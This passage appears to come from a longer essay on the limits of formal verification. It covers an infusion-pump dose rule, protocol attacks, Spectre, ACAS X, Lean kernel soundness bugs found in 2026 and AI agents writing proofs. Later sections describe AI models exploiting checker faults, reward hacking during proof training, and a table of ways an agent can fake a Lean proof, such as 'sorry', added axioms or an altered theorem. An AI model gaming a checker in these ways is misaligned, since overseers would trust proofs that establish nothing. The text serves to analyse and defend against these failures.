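D(t) − D(t − 60) ≤ 100 for every time t

At 13:01 the total is 200 and an hour earlier it was 0, so the run above violates the formula. Somebody still has to approve a choice in this formula, which allows 10 mL at 12:59 and another 10 mL at exactly 13:59 because the first dose already counts towards D(12:59).

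The program has to change too. Suppose it stores one total for each minute, and delivers r only if r is at most 100 minus the sum of the stored totals. Sixty totals look like enough, one for the current minute and 59 for the minutes before it. But a dose of 10 mL at 12:00:50 would drop out of memory at 13:00:00, and the pump could give another 10 mL at 13:00:10, only 59 minutes and 20 seconds after the first. A proof attempt would fail here, and the engineer would discover that she needs 61 totals. Each dose then stays in memory for at least 60 minutes, and the invariant is

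D(t) − D(t − 60) ≤ sum of the stored totals ≤ 100

However, D counts what the program commanded, and the proof still assumes that the motor pushes out no more than that. If a supplier starts shipping drug cylinders 10% wider, each turn of the motor pushes out 21% more, because volume grows with the square of the width. The patient can then get 12.1 mL in an hour even though D never rises by more than 100.

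Manufacturer B can allow for some error. If the motor pushes out at most 5% more than commanded, lowering the limit from 100 to 95 keeps the real volume below 10 mL. But the 5% comes from a technician's measurements, which don't hold for the wider cylinder. A percentage margin also doesn't help against gravity flow, which happens when the commanded amount is zero.

### A protocol proved for honest users

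In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two computers confirm each other's identity over a network. Let the two be Alice and her bank. Each has a public key, which anybody can use to encrypt a message, and a secret key, which is necessary to read it. Apart from the steps that fetch the public keys, the protocol has three messages:

1. Alice sends the bank a new random number Nₐ and her name, encrypted for the bank.
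2. The bank sends back Nₐ and a random number of its own, N_b, encrypted for Alice.
3. Alice sends back N_b, encrypted for the bank.

Only the bank can read the first message, so Alice concludes that whoever returned Nₐ is the bank. The bank reasons the same way about N_b.

In *A Logic of Authentication*, Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989) analysed the protocol with a logic that derives what each party can justifiably believe after each message. They proved that both parties end up knowing each other's public key, and that each has a secret it believes the other will accept as shared only by the two of them. The analysis also exposed a weakness, because the proof had to assume that the public keys were current. But the proof also assumed from the start that each party's random number was a secret between the two, and Burrows and colleagues stated that they did not try to deal with untrustworthy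 participants.

*An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) describes an attack that needs such a participant. Ivan is an ordinary network user with his own key, and Alice starts a normal session with him.

| Message | Contents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alice to Ivan | Nₐ and Alice's name, encrypted for Ivan | Ivan reads Nₐ. |
| Ivan to the bank, posing as Alice | Nₐ and Alice's name, encrypted for the bank | The bank believes Alice is calling. |
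| Bank to Alice, intercepted by Ivan | Nₐ and N_b, encrypted for Alice | Ivan can't read it. |
| Ivan to Alice | The same message, unchanged | Alice takes it for Ivan's reply. |
| Alice to Ivan | N_b, encrypted for Ivan | Ivan reads N_b. |
| Ivan to the bank, posing as Alice | N_b, encrypted for the bank | The bank accepts Ivan as Alice. |

Alice decrypts the bank's message for Ivan, so he doesn't need to break any encryption. He can then order a transfer from her account and quote both numbers as proof of identity. Lowe's repair adds the bank's name to the second message. Alice expects Ivan's name there, so she rejects the message he forwards.

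In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (1996), Lowe used a model checker to test the protocol against two specifications, one for each direction of authentication. The original protocol met the specification that Alice never completes a session with the bank unless the bank took part. It failed the reverse specification, that the bank never completes a session with Alice unless Alice took part, and the failing run was the attack. The model checker found no attack on the repaired protocol with one Alice and one bank, and Lowe proved by hand that an attack on any larger system would imply an attack on this small one.

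Lowe called the earlier proof incorrect, which seems too harsh because the attack lies outside what Burrows and colleagues set out to cover. But users of an open network needed a theorem that covered dishonest participants, and the earlier proof did not provide one. Lowe's own result is also limited. His model assumes that an intruder can read an encrypted message only with the right key, so it would not cover a flaw in the encryption itself.

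### Two proofs and the gap between them

WPA2 is a security protocol for Wi-Fi. When a laptop joins a network, it and the access point exchange four messages, called a handshake, to create a fresh session key. They then encrypt each packet with that key and a nonce, which must not repeat while the key is in use.

Vanhoef and Piessens broke this handshake in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, noting that by 2017 it was 14 years old and had a security proof. Vanhoef said in a 2017 talk of the same title that the proof dates from 2005 and established that the negotiated key stays secret. In his 2017 conference slides on the attacks, he also mentions a separate proof for the encryption protocol.

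The attack makes the laptop install the same key twice. The laptop installs the key after receiving the third message, then sends the fourth to confirm. If an attacker blocks that confirmation, the access point sends the third message again. The laptop accepts it, reinstalls the key it is already using, and resets its nonce to the starting value. The next packets therefore reuse earlier nonces.

A repeated nonce is dangerous because the key and the nonce together determine a string of bits, k, that hides the message. Write ⊕ for the operation that compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. Two packets m₁ and m₂ sent with the same nonce become c₁ = m₁ ⊕ k and c₂ = m₂ ⊕ k, so

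c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂

The attacker can compute the left side from the intercepted packets. If he knows or can guess m₁, he can compute m₂. The Black Hat conference version of *Key Reinstallation Attacks* adds that the damage depends on the encryption method. With CCMP an attacker can decrypt packets, and with TKIP or GCMP he can also inject them.

The attack contradicts neither theorem. The attacker never needs to learn the negotiated key, and the guarantee for the encryption applies only while nonces don't repeat. Neither proof covered the moment when a device installs the key, which determines whether nonces repeat.

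Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures to the attack, then found ways to bypass them in 2018. Other researchers later modeled the handshake and the encryption together, in a formal model where an attacker can exploit a repeated nonce. The model reproduces the attack when it has no countermeasures, and the researchers proved that the keys stay secret once improved countermeasures are added.

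### Braking logic on a wet runway

Specifications for physical machines often replace a condition that people care about with one that sensors can measure. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw in heavy rain, with a tailwind, and ran off the end of the runway. Two of the 70 people on board died.

An aircraft slows down after landing with wheel brakes, with spoilers that destroy the lift of the wings, and with reverse thrust from the engines. Reverse thrust in the air can be fatal. In 1991 a reverser deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 during its climb, and all 223 people on board died. The A320's designers therefore needed the software to know whether the aircraft was on the ground, and they defined this roughly as follows:

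- reverse thrust: both main landing gear legs carry enough weight
- spoilers: both legs carry enough weight, or the wheels are turning fast enough

In Warsaw the aircraft touched down gently, on its right leg first. The left leg took about nine seconds longer to carry enough weight, and the wheels did not spin up on the wet surface as they would on a dry runway. Until then the aircraft was on the runway but did not meet the software's definition of being on the ground, so the spoilers and reversers did not deploy.

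The software did what its specification required, and a formal proof of this would have succeeded. The specification addressed one safety property, that these devices never deploy in flight, but did not guarantee another, that they deploy soon after touchdown. The two properties conflict because a looser test for being on the ground deploys the devices sooner after landing but also makes deployment in flight more likely. The Polish investigators attributed the accident mainly to the crew's decisions in the bad weather, so the logic was only a contributing factor.

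### Secrets that leak through timing

Most proofs about software use a model of the processor that contains registers and memory but says nothing about how long each step takes. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that exploits this omission. It can use a harmless-looking line such as

if x < length(A) then y := B[4096 × A[x]]

where A and B are lists in memory and the attacker supplies x. The attack has five steps:

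1. The attacker runs the line many times with valid values of x, so that the processor learns to predict that the check will pass.
2. He then supplies an x far beyond the end of A, chosen so that A[x] is a secret byte s belonging to somebody else.
3. While the processor waits for the length of A to arrive from slow memory, it runs ahead on its prediction. It reads s and loads B[4096 × s] into the cache, a small fast memory.
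4. The check fails. The processor discards its results, and y keeps its old value.
5. The cache still holds the entry from B. The attacker times a read from each possible position, and the one fast read reveals s.

A Hoare triple about this line remains true throughout, because y never receives a wrong value. The existing functional proofs, including seL4's, therefore remained valid theorems about registers and memory, but they had never covered what an attacker can learn from timing.

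Researchers have since put timing into the model, usually indirectly. They let O(p, s) be the list of everything an attacker might observe when a program runs on public data p and secret data s, such as which memory addresses it uses and which branches it takes. The program has to satisfy

O(p, s₁) = O(p, s₂) for all p, s₁ and s₂

so that the observations are the same whatever the secret is. ("Secret independent", in Cryspen's advertising, refers to a property of this kind.) To cover Spectre, O also has to include the steps that the processor takes on a wrong prediction and later discards. In 2020 Marco Guarnieri and colleagues published a tool that checks whether those steps reveal anything that the ordinary run doesn't. It found programs that still leaked after a compiler had added its protection against Spectre.

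O is a guess about how the chip behaves. In 2024 another group published GoFetch, an attack on Apple's M-series processors. These chips scan data for values that resemble memory addresses and fetch the contents of those addresses before the program requests them. A program can use the same addresses for every secret, pass the test above, and still leak its key, because O leaves out these early fetches. Manufacturers rarely publish enough detail for anyone to confirm that O is complete.

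### Proving that two aircraft stay apart

A proof about a moving machine needs an environment model that includes motion. ACAS X is a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration develops for airliners. When another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close, it advises the pilot to climb, descend or limit her vertical speed. It takes its advice from a large table of scores, which a computer optimised in advance to prevent collisions without disturbing pilots too often. (A version for drones, ACAS Xu, became a standard test for proofs about neural networks.)

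Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked with the development team on a version called run 13. They counted it as a collision if the intruder came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Their model is hybrid, which means that it combines the steps of a program with equations for continuous motion. *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, a later paper on hybrid systems, gives the theorem in a compact form (*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) writes L with extra indices):

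(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

The brackets mean that "nocol", the absence of a collision, is true after every run of the program inside them. The star repeats the program any number of times, and ∪ is a choice. In each round ACAS X either issues a new advisory that passes the test L or keeps the old one, the pilot picks any acceleration that complies, and the aircraft move according to

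r′ = −r_v, h′ = −v, v′ = a

Here r is the horizontal distance, r_v the closing speed, h the intruder's relative height, v the pilot's vertical speed relative to the intruder, and a her acceleration. A prime marks a rate of change.

Most of the work went into L. For an instruction to climb, L is based on the lowest path that an obedient pilot could fly, on which she accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity until she reaches the advised rate, then holds it. L is true if, at every future moment, the intruder is more than 500 feet horizontally from this path or more than 100 feet below it. Any obedient pilot flies on or above this path, so no collision can happen if L is true. L plays the same role here as the invariant I in the dose check. Further proofs allow for a delay before the pilot reacts.

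This theorem covers any system whose advice satisfies L, but it doesn't show that ACAS X's advice does. Jeannin and colleagues therefore compared L with the ACAS X table at all 648,591,384,375 of its grid points. Assuming a pilot who reacts after three seconds, they found 15.2 billion points, or 2.3%, where the table's advice didn't satisfy L but another available advisory would have. The remaining 97.7% aren't all safe, because they include points where no advisory satisfies L.

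A follow-up paper, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), describes a bad advisory. A pilot is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. An intruder 4,000 feet ahead and 600 feet above her is descending at 1,500 feet per minute and will pass her in 20 seconds. If she keeps climbing, she gains 660 feet while the intruder descends 500, so she passes 560 feet above it. But ACAS X issues an advisory not to climb. She levels off after gaining about 68 feet, and the intruder, now 100 feet above her starting height, passes 32 feet above her.

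Many of the 15 billion cases are less alarming, because ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later. The 2016 paper therefore adds a weaker test of whether a second advisory could still prevent a collision. Between 32 million and 899 million points failed this test, depending on how quickly and how sharply the pilot manoeuvres. Some of these failures may still be false alarms, because the conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary.

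The results changed the design. In a case much like the one above, the 2015 analysis traced the fault to the table's poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began improving that estimate. They had found the 2016 example independently by simulation, so such faults could also be found without the proof. The proof, however, systematically covered the whole grid, which took eight days on 480 processor cores for the later paper.

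The theorem assumes exact knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds, an intruder that flies in a straight line with no avoidance system of its own, and a pilot who never turns. The comparison also ignores the corrections ACAS X makes in flight, such as those near the ground, and covers only the grid points, although ACAS X interpolates between them. For these reasons, Jeannin and colleagues called the comparison a thorough test, not a verification. The straight-line assumption is the most worrying for a real encounter. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) relaxes it by treating the encounter as a game in which the intruder can change course.

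### Checking the specification

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes its theorem, but it can't check whether the theorem is the intended one. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, call this specification risk and leave it to people, who can reduce it in a few ways.

One is to look at what the specification allows. An engineer can have a solver generate runs that satisfy the clock-hour rule and show them to a nurse. Even a nurse who knows no logic may object to 20 mL in two minutes. The engineer could also ask for the largest total in any 60 minutes, and the solver would return 200. But an engineer who thinks to ask for that already understands the rolling limit and could have specified it. Generated examples help more with mistakes that nobody suspects, as long as people see a run that reveals the mistake.

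Another check looks for vacuous specifications, which hold only because the situation they describe never occurs in the model. "After an alarm, the pump gives no dose for five minutes" is true of any model in which the alarm never sounds. To detect this, an engineer uses the solver to search for a run in which the alarm sounds, or replaces the conclusion with something false and sees whether the proof still succeeds. IBM researchers reported in 1997 that about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem.

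The ACAS X theorem would have been vacuous if the program in brackets could get stuck, since a claim about every run is true when there are no runs. Jeannin and colleagues avoided this by always letting the system keep its current advisory. The clock-hour rule is wrong but not vacuous, so a vacuity check would not catch the error.

### Monitors that check the model in use

Wrong assumptions about the world can also come to light during operation. Suppose the pump has a flow sensor in the tube, and once a second a small program checks that

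measured flow ≤ commanded flow + sensor error

If drug moves while the motor is off, the check fails, and the program sounds an alarm and clamps the tube. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives such checks from a hybrid model, with a proof that whenever the check passes, the model allows the change the sensors measured, so the safety theorem still applies.

A monitor needs something safe to switch to. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complicated, unverified controller runs the machine most of the time, with a simple verified controller in reserve. Let R be a set of states from which the simple controller can always keep the machine safe. A command from the complicated controller goes through only if every state the machine could reach before the next check is in R. Otherwise the simple controller takes over. Jeannin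 and colleagues suggested something similar for ACAS X, a monitor that checks the table's advice against the safe region and replaces it where necessary.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, recommend external checks for AI components in general, because engineers don't know exactly how these components work. The checker can sometimes be conventional software with strong assurance. But they concede that for a task such as recognising objects on a road, the checker may also need to use AI, which would make it hard to verify too.

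Monitors have other limits. They check only what the sensors measure, so the pump's monitor would miss a wrong drug concentration. They also repeat any error in the specification, so a monitor built from the clock-hour rule would raise no alarm at 13:01. And a safe fallback may not exist. Jeannin and colleagues counted more than 10 billion grid points at which no available advisory met their conditions. Clamping the tube is a reasonable response if the pump delivers a painkiller, but it could kill a patient who needs the drug to maintain blood pressure.

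## Whether the proof checker can be trusted

The last assumption behind Manufacturer B's theorem was that the proof checker was right to accept the proof. The hospital could have an expert read the proof instead, but some proofs are now too long for anyone to read.

In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, announced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in Lean in 11 days, with occasional instructions from one researcher. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, and is more than five times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Reading it at one line per second, which is too fast to check the mathematics, would take a person 451 days at eight hours a day. Andrew Wiles's proof, published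 in 1995, was 129 pages long. Mathematicians had spent two months checking an earlier version when one of them asked the question that exposed a serious gap.

Kevin Buzzard, who started a community project in 2024 to formalise the theorem in Lean, said that Claude's proof makes "no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics". Anyone who agrees with him is mostly trusting the checker.

### Why the author of a proof doesn't matter

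The core of a proof checker is its kernel, a small program that accepts or rejects each step. The idea comes from Edinburgh LCF, a proof assistant of the 1970s. As *50 years of proof assistants* explains, only the rules of inference in LCF's kernel could produce an object of the type "theorem". However complicated the rest of the program became, a bug there could not create a false theorem.

Lean also stores the whole proof, so that the kernel can recheck it. It treats a statement as a type, much as "whole number" is a type, and a proof as an expression of that type. Suppose `f` is a proof that if `given ≤ 100`, then the subtraction `100 − given` does not wrap round, and `a` is a proof that `given ≤ 100`. Then `f` applied to `a` is a proof that the subtraction does not wrap round. The kernel checks that the statement proved by `a` matches the condition in `f`. If `a` proved only that `given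 ≤ 101`, the kernel would reject the combination.

The kernel checks a proof the same way whether it came from an engineer, a search program or an AI model that guessed. So the hospital does not have to trust Manufacturer B, or whatever Manufacturer B used to find the proof. According to *Trust*, a guide to what Lean users rely on, users still have to trust Lean's logic, the kernel and the computer it runs on. They also have to trust any axioms, which are statements the proof uses without proving them, and read the theorem's statement to confirm that it means what they want.

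The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line and mentions only whole numbers. The statement about the pump includes the model of the chip, the clock and the motor, so someone has much more to read.

### One proof of False

In logic, "False" is a statement that has no proof. If a kernel accepts a proof of it, that kernel can be made to accept any statement, including that the pump never exceeds 10 mL or that it always does. To see why, suppose somebody has proofs of both P and not-P, and let Q be any other statement. "P or Q" follows from P, and since not-P rules out P, Q must be true.

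A dishonest supplier could hide a proof of False deep in a long proof of a believable theorem, which might even be true.

Researchers therefore look for faults in a kernel by trying to make it accept a proof of False, and in 2026 AI models helped them do so several times.

### Three ways to check the checker

Lean's reference manual recommends different checks for honest and malicious proofs, and treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is partly because a Lean file can run arbitrary programs while Lean processes it, and such a program could tamper with the theorem or with Lean itself.

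**Listing the axioms.** In Lean, one command prints every axiom a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three standard axioms, and the Fermat proof uses only those. An unfinished proof appears in the list as an extra axiom, and so does any assumption someone has slipped in. Jason Rute, in a post on the Lean community's chat forum, thought each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust (Rute (2025)).

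A tool called comparator builds the suspect proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and exports it as plain data. A kernel then checks that data from scratch in a separate process outside the sandbox, where the supplier's programs can't interfere. The user writes the theorem's statement in a separate trusted file, and comparator confirms that the proof is of that statement. This also guards against an AI agent that alters the theorem it was supposed to prove.

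**Using several kernels.** Other programmers have written kernels for Lean, including Chris Bailey's nanoda, written in Rust, and Lean4lean, written in Lean itself. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* reports that the latter can check all of Mathlib while running 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. Carneiro is also working on a proof that such a kernel is correct. If two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug (Lean 2026). Comparator can run nanoda alongside the official kernel, but the example settings in Lean's package registry leave this off.

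### The faults of 2026

On 22 July the Lean developers fixed a soundness bug, a fault that lets the kernel accept a false theorem. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.1, the bug could be exploited only by a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect comparator.

Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which mathematicians have tried for decades to settle. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, but on 28 July Kiran Gopinathan traced it to a missing check and reduced it to a short proof of False. The Lean developers proposed a fix one hour after his report,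 according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

This bug got past more of the defences. The proof needed no suspicious axiom, and Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.2 confirm that the bug worked even against comparator. Nanoda did not have the same bug, but a week-old version also accepted the Collatz file because of an unrelated bug. A current version would have rejected the file.

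In August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more ways to prove False, which he had found with the company's internal models. In September, the security company Trail of Bits reported a different kind of fault. Lean can settle some claims by running compiled code and accepting the answer, but for one text-handling function the compiled code did not match the logical definition in an extreme case. This contradiction made it possible to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* stresses that the kernel was not at fault. The proof depended on an additional axiom that treats the compiled code's answers as correct, and this axiom appeared in the proof's axiom list.

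| Fault in Lean | What it got past | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing check for stray variables in some definitions (July) | The official kernel, if a malicious program shares its process | Rechecking in a separate process |
| Missing check on some parts of nested data types (July) | The official kernel, even in a separate process, and lean4lean | A current version of nanoda |
| Cache that made an answer depend on earlier questions (August) | The official kernel | Nanoda |
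| Test that answered "no" when it should have rejected an ill-formed expression (August) | The official kernel and nanoda | Probably lean4lean |
| Overflow of a 32-bit counter in the runtime (August) | The official kernel | Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda |
| Compiled code that disagreed with its definition (September) | Proofs that trust compiled code | Listing the axioms |

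The table is incomplete. The Lean (2026) notes for version 4.33.0 list another soundness bug that affected comparator unless the user also ran an external checker. Kernels also rely on code written by other people. Older versions of GMP, a standard library for arithmetic with large numbers, had bugs that could make Lean accept wrong results in rare cases, according to Lean's notes (2026) for version 4.33.1. The runtime overflow exposed by the attack on lean-zip was also in the layer beneath the kernel.

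### What a second kernel adds

Every kernel fault in the table got past the official kernel. Some other check would have stopped each one, but no single alternative kernel caught them all. Lean4lean shared the July bug because its author had ported that part of the code from the official kernel. Nanoda shared one of the August bugs even though its code is independent. Knight and Leveson's experiment also found shared faults in separately written versions of one program.

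A second kernel is still a very strong check against honest mistakes, because a proof that goes wrong by accident would have to hit a bug in both kernels at once. It gives weaker protection against an attacker who is searching for bugs. He can look for a bug in each kernel separately and then combine them in a single file, as the Collatz file did. His work is then closer to the sum of the two searches than to their product. Each further kernel adds another search, and he also has to make all the exploits work in the same file.

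### Whether repairs can keep up

The Lean developers have a good case that their system became stronger in 2026. They fixed the reported faults quickly, and the postmortem describes the Collatz bug as an error in the program, not in Lean's logic. They also added checks that go beyond the known bugs. For example, according to Lean's notes (2026) for version 4.34.0, the kernel now checks the rules it generates for each new data type, which it used to install unchecked. The same notes say that Selsam's three faults need a deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from untrusted sources and not for people who check only their own work. AI models helped to find every fault in the table, which suggests that finding faults became easier, not that kernels got worse. Other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too; Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports them in Isabelle.

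After the Collatz episode, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, nevertheless said that this was "going to keep happening" because AI models are very good at exploiting such bugs (Openwall (2026)). In an earlier forum discussion about a fault that a theorem-proving model from DeepSeek had used, Rute (2025) doubted that there would always be bugs, since the code that needs to be trusted could shrink to a small, heavily inspected core. Rute also suggested that the model might have mistaken the faulty step for legitimate reasoning.

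A more serious worry is that training can teach a model to look for faults in the checker. AI companies train models to write proofs by rewarding them when a checker accepts the result, so a false proof that exploits a fault earns the same reward as a real one. This can happen without the model intending to deceive. Quick repairs are less reassuring here, because the fix for the Collatz bug came an hour after somebody reported it, and a model in training does not report the faults it finds.

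Two people who work on formal methods have bet $256 on this question. One of them, Max, predicts that within a year somebody will publish an AI-generated Lean proof of an apparently significant result that passes comparator but has a flaw that experienced Lean programmers will need at least 48 hours to find. He argues that commercial pressure to train on proofs is strong and that models trained by reward regularly cheat. He also says it is unclear whether OpenAI was looking for all the soundness bugs it found or came across some when a model cheated in training.

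Thomas, who writes and reviews programs that extend Lean, bets against him. Thomas also expects more soundness bugs, and expects AI models to exploit them, but he thinks people will notice. The exported proof is inert data, so people can examine it with as many tools as they like, and a trick that fools the kernel tends to look odd when examined another way. For instance, the faulty definition in the Collatz file produces an error when written as ordinary Lean code.

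Thomas seems right about small files. He admits he worries more about a small exploit inside a very large proof, and the Fermat proof shows that AI models can already write proofs of that size. Automated tools would have to do nearly all the inspection of such a proof. But the result of the bet may be weak evidence about kernels, because Max also wins if the flaw is a subtly wrong theorem statement, which no kernel can detect.

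A hospital that keeps Manufacturer B's proof can recheck it whenever a better kernel becomes available, and withdraw the pump if the proof fails. An AI company that finds a fault in its checker can also recheck its model's old proofs, but by then it has already rewarded the model for the false ones.

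## Proofs that AI systems write for deployed software

A kernel checks a proof the same way no matter who wrote it, so Manufacturer B could leave most of the proving to AI agents. In 2026 several groups did this for software that people already use, following much the same process. People and AI models write a specification together, and people approve it. Agents then write the proof, and the program too if it doesn't exist yet. The proof checker either accepts the result or reports which step failed, and if it failed, the agents try again. People review what the proof checker can't verify, mainly whether the specification, the model and the assumptions are right.

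If an agent gave the pump 60 one-minute totals, one too few for the hospital's limit, its proof would fail, and the agent could add the missing total without a person spotting the mistake. But if a model had drafted the clock-hour limit in place of the hospital's and nobody had noticed, the checker would accept a program that obeys the wrong rule.

### Submissions that compile but prove nothing

An agent whose task is to make a file compile can often do so without proving the theorem. These are some ways to "prove" in Lean that the pump obeys its limit:

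| What the agent does | Lean's response | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Writes "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof | A warning, but no error | A search for the word, or the list of axioms |
| Adds an axiom that the pump never exceeds its limit | None | The list of axioms |
| Adds a condition to the theorem, such as "if nobody presses the button" | None | Comparing the theorem with the approved copy |
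| Leaves the theorem alone but redefines "delivered" as 0 | None | Comparing every definition that the theorem uses with the approved copy |

In *QEDIA* (2026), a project that verifies programs for quantum computers, a leading agent fixes the theorem statements and other agents prove them. The leader accepts a proof only if the statement is unchanged, the whole library builds without errors, and Lean lists no axioms beyond the standard ones. The leader also searches the source for placeholders, for settings that bypass the kernel, and for the command `native_decide`, which trusts compiled code. That command is risky even when no one is trying to cheat. In a test reported in *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026), Lean accepted a proof of False because the compiled code was older than its definition. The leader is also a language model, so the source search partly depends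 on a model's judgement, but Lean and ordinary scripts can do the other checks.

*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) ties each acceptance to a specific file, so that an agent can't pass the checks with one version and deliver another. It also warns that an agent may use information that a benchmark's rules exclude, which makes its published score misleading even though the proof is valid.

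None of these checks helps if the approved statement was wrong. In *Quantum Cryptography and Autoformalization in Lean* (2026), an AI model wrote a protocol in which Alice and Bob computed their key by combining both of their secret strings. Neither had both strings, so nobody could have run the protocol. The definition broke no rule of logic, and it took human review to catch the error.

### Signal's encryption library

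The messaging app Signal uses an encryption protocol that also protects WhatsApp and Google Messages, and implements it in a library called libsignal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, presents proofs about a compiled copy of libsignal. The team, from Google DeepMind and Google, produced the proofs with AI agents in four weeks.

The proofs concern two parts of the protocol. The first is a handshake called PQXDH, which lets two people agree on a shared secret even if one of them is offline and has only left some key material on a server. The second, the Triple Ratchet, keeps changing the keys during the conversation. In simplified form, each message moves a chain key c one step forward:

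(c′, m) = KDF(c)

KDF is a function that nobody can feasibly run backwards, m is the key for this message, and c′ is the next chain key. The phone deletes c and m after use, so a thief who steals c′ can't recover the keys to earlier messages. This is forward secrecy. The thief can still compute the later keys in the chain, so the two phones regularly agree on a fresh secret s and mix it into the key k from which new chains start:

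k′ = KDF(k, s)

A thief who knows k but not s can't follow the rest of the conversation. Signal calls this post-compromise security and describes it as the mirror image of forward secrecy. The Triple Ratchet mixes the output of two such mechanisms, an older one and one designed to withstand quantum computers.

Chaudhuri and colleagues prove both properties, along with authentication (the property that Lowe's attack violated) and the secrecy of the handshake. They use two styles of proof. Symbolic proofs treat encryption as Lowe did, as a box that opens only with the right key. Computational proofs allow the attacker to run any efficient algorithm, and typically establish something of the form

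chance of breaking the protocol ≤ chance of breaking the primitives + a negligible amount

where the primitives are the basic cryptographic operations, such as the KDF.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, about 1.2 million lines of Lean contain the reasoning about the protocol. Another 5.3 million connect that reasoning to the library's machine instructions. That makes 6.5 million lines, the figure in the paper. (The summary attached to the announcement, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, gives "over three million".)

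The proofs are about the binary, so users don't have to trust the compiler, as with seL4's extended proof. Instead, they have to trust a formal description of AArch64, the Arm instruction set. The description and the specifications total about 26,000 lines. CompCert's fault with the PowerPC offset was in a description of this kind.

A reader of *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) asked who was going to read six million lines of Lean. Nobody needs to read them all if Lean's kernel is sound, but someone must still read the 26,000 lines of dense definitions, which would fill more than two and a half paperbacks at the same reader's estimate of 10,000 lines each. Schneier quotes DeepMind as saying that human experts reviewed every specification and that agents selected 1% of the codebase for people to check again, which is about 65,000 lines if "codebase" means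 all the Lean code.

The team found no new vulnerabilities. To test whether the method would have exposed any, it put two long-fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). Such a proof is much better evidence that code is insecure than a failure to find a security proof, because agents can fail for many reasons. The results also show that the specifications are strong enough to rule out those two bugs. But the team chose bugs it already knew about, so the test provides little evidence about kinds of bug that nobody has thought of.

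### Whether Signal is "safe"

Tom's Hardware took the result to mean that "Signal is safe". That claim is too broad. The same article rightly warns that somebody could add message-copying code to the app, and that a proof like this one probably wouldn't catch it.

The proofs assume that the low-level cryptography works. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, they replace it with contracts and assumptions. A contract states what a function returns, for instance the result of the key exchange as the standard defines it. If the code behind the contract has a bug, the theorem may not apply. Even if that code is correct, nobody has proved that the mathematical problems it relies on are hard. Libnanews adds that PQXDH is meant to keep messages secret from attackers with quantum computers, but that its mutual authentication still depends on an older kind of assumption.

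The team compiled libsignal for Linux on an Arm processor, with some scaffolding around it, so ETV Bharat's claim that the proof goes down to "the exact code running on devices" also needs a qualification. iPhones don't run Linux, so the library on an iPhone is a different binary. WhatsApp and Google Messages use the protocol, but a theorem about one binary doesn't transfer to the code those companies ship.

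The analysis did not include the whole mobile app (Infobae, *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado*, 2026), and it can't protect a phone that somebody else controls. Spyware can read a message on the screen after libsignal has decrypted it correctly. Post-compromise security helps only after an intruder has lost access. Messages can also reach the wrong person without any attack. In March 2025, senior US officials discussed air strikes on Yemen in a Signal group to which one of them had accidentally added a journalist. The encryption protected the messages in transit, but the journalist could read them because he was a member of the group.

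DeepMind's claims to be first also vary in strength. In the paper, the team claims the first proofs that connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. ETV Bharat quotes Kohli and Chaudhuri making the broader and less defensible claim that nobody had formally verified the implementation of such a protocol by any method.

### Proofs that start from source code

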